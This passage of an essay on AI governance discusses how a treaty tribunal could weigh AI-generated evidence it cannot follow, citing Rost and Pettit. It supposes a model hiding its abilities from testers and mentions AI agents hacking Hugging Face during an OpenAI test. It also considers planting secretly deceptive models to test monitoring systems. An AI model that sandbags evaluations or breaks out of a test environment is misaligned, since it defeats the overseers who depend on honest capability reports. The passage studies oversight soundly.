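Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand such a system. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning that nobody has the tools to see it, a problem that better tools could solve. Or it may be incomprehensible, meaning that people could see every step and still not follow it. He thinks that in the second case republicans would need a new theory of what it means to contest a decision.

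The board and tribunal in the halt order example are human, so Rost's main case does not apply to them directly. But he expects the problem to arise sooner, as AI systems take on advisory roles. The board would probably use AI to search training records that are too long for people to read. Suppose its system reports that the model is hiding its abilities from testers, based on patterns in the model's internal numbers that no human can interpret, and the developer's system disagrees. The judges would then have conflicting expert evidence from two AI systems and be unable to follow the reasoning behind either.

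Judges can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. If an AI system reports that the model can break into a certain kind of network, the tribunal can have engineers build such a network and let the model try. The engineers would have to isolate the network well, since AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026.

Where no such demonstration is possible, the tribunal can test the AI systems that serve as witnesses. It could give each system a set of models, some of which engineers had secretly trained to hide their abilities, and count how many of these the system detected. It could also use several systems from rival companies, much as Rost suggests that any AI with a role in government would need others to check it. Two systems that each miss one deception in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent,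 but one in ten if they always made the same mistakes. Companies train their systems on similar data by similar methods, so the systems probably share many weaknesses and the true figure would lie between the two.

The treaty would have to say which side loses when nobody can check the evidence in any of these ways. It could require the developer to give a safety argument that people can follow, and stop the training run if the developer cannot. As models became more capable, this rule might eventually halt all frontier training, which Aguirre might welcome and the head of Nvidia would not. Whether to adopt the rule is a choice about how much risk to accept, so governments should make it openly when they write the treaty rather than leave it to judges in the middle of a case.

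Rost's argument gives no reason to prefer leaving these decisions to companies or to the two leading governments, because their managers and officials would depend on the same kinds of AI systems and would not have to defend the results before a tribunal. But the argument does weaken Pettit's comparison of challengers with editors. An editor can read the article, whereas this tribunal might uphold a challenge only because the developer's AI system had done better in tests than the board's.
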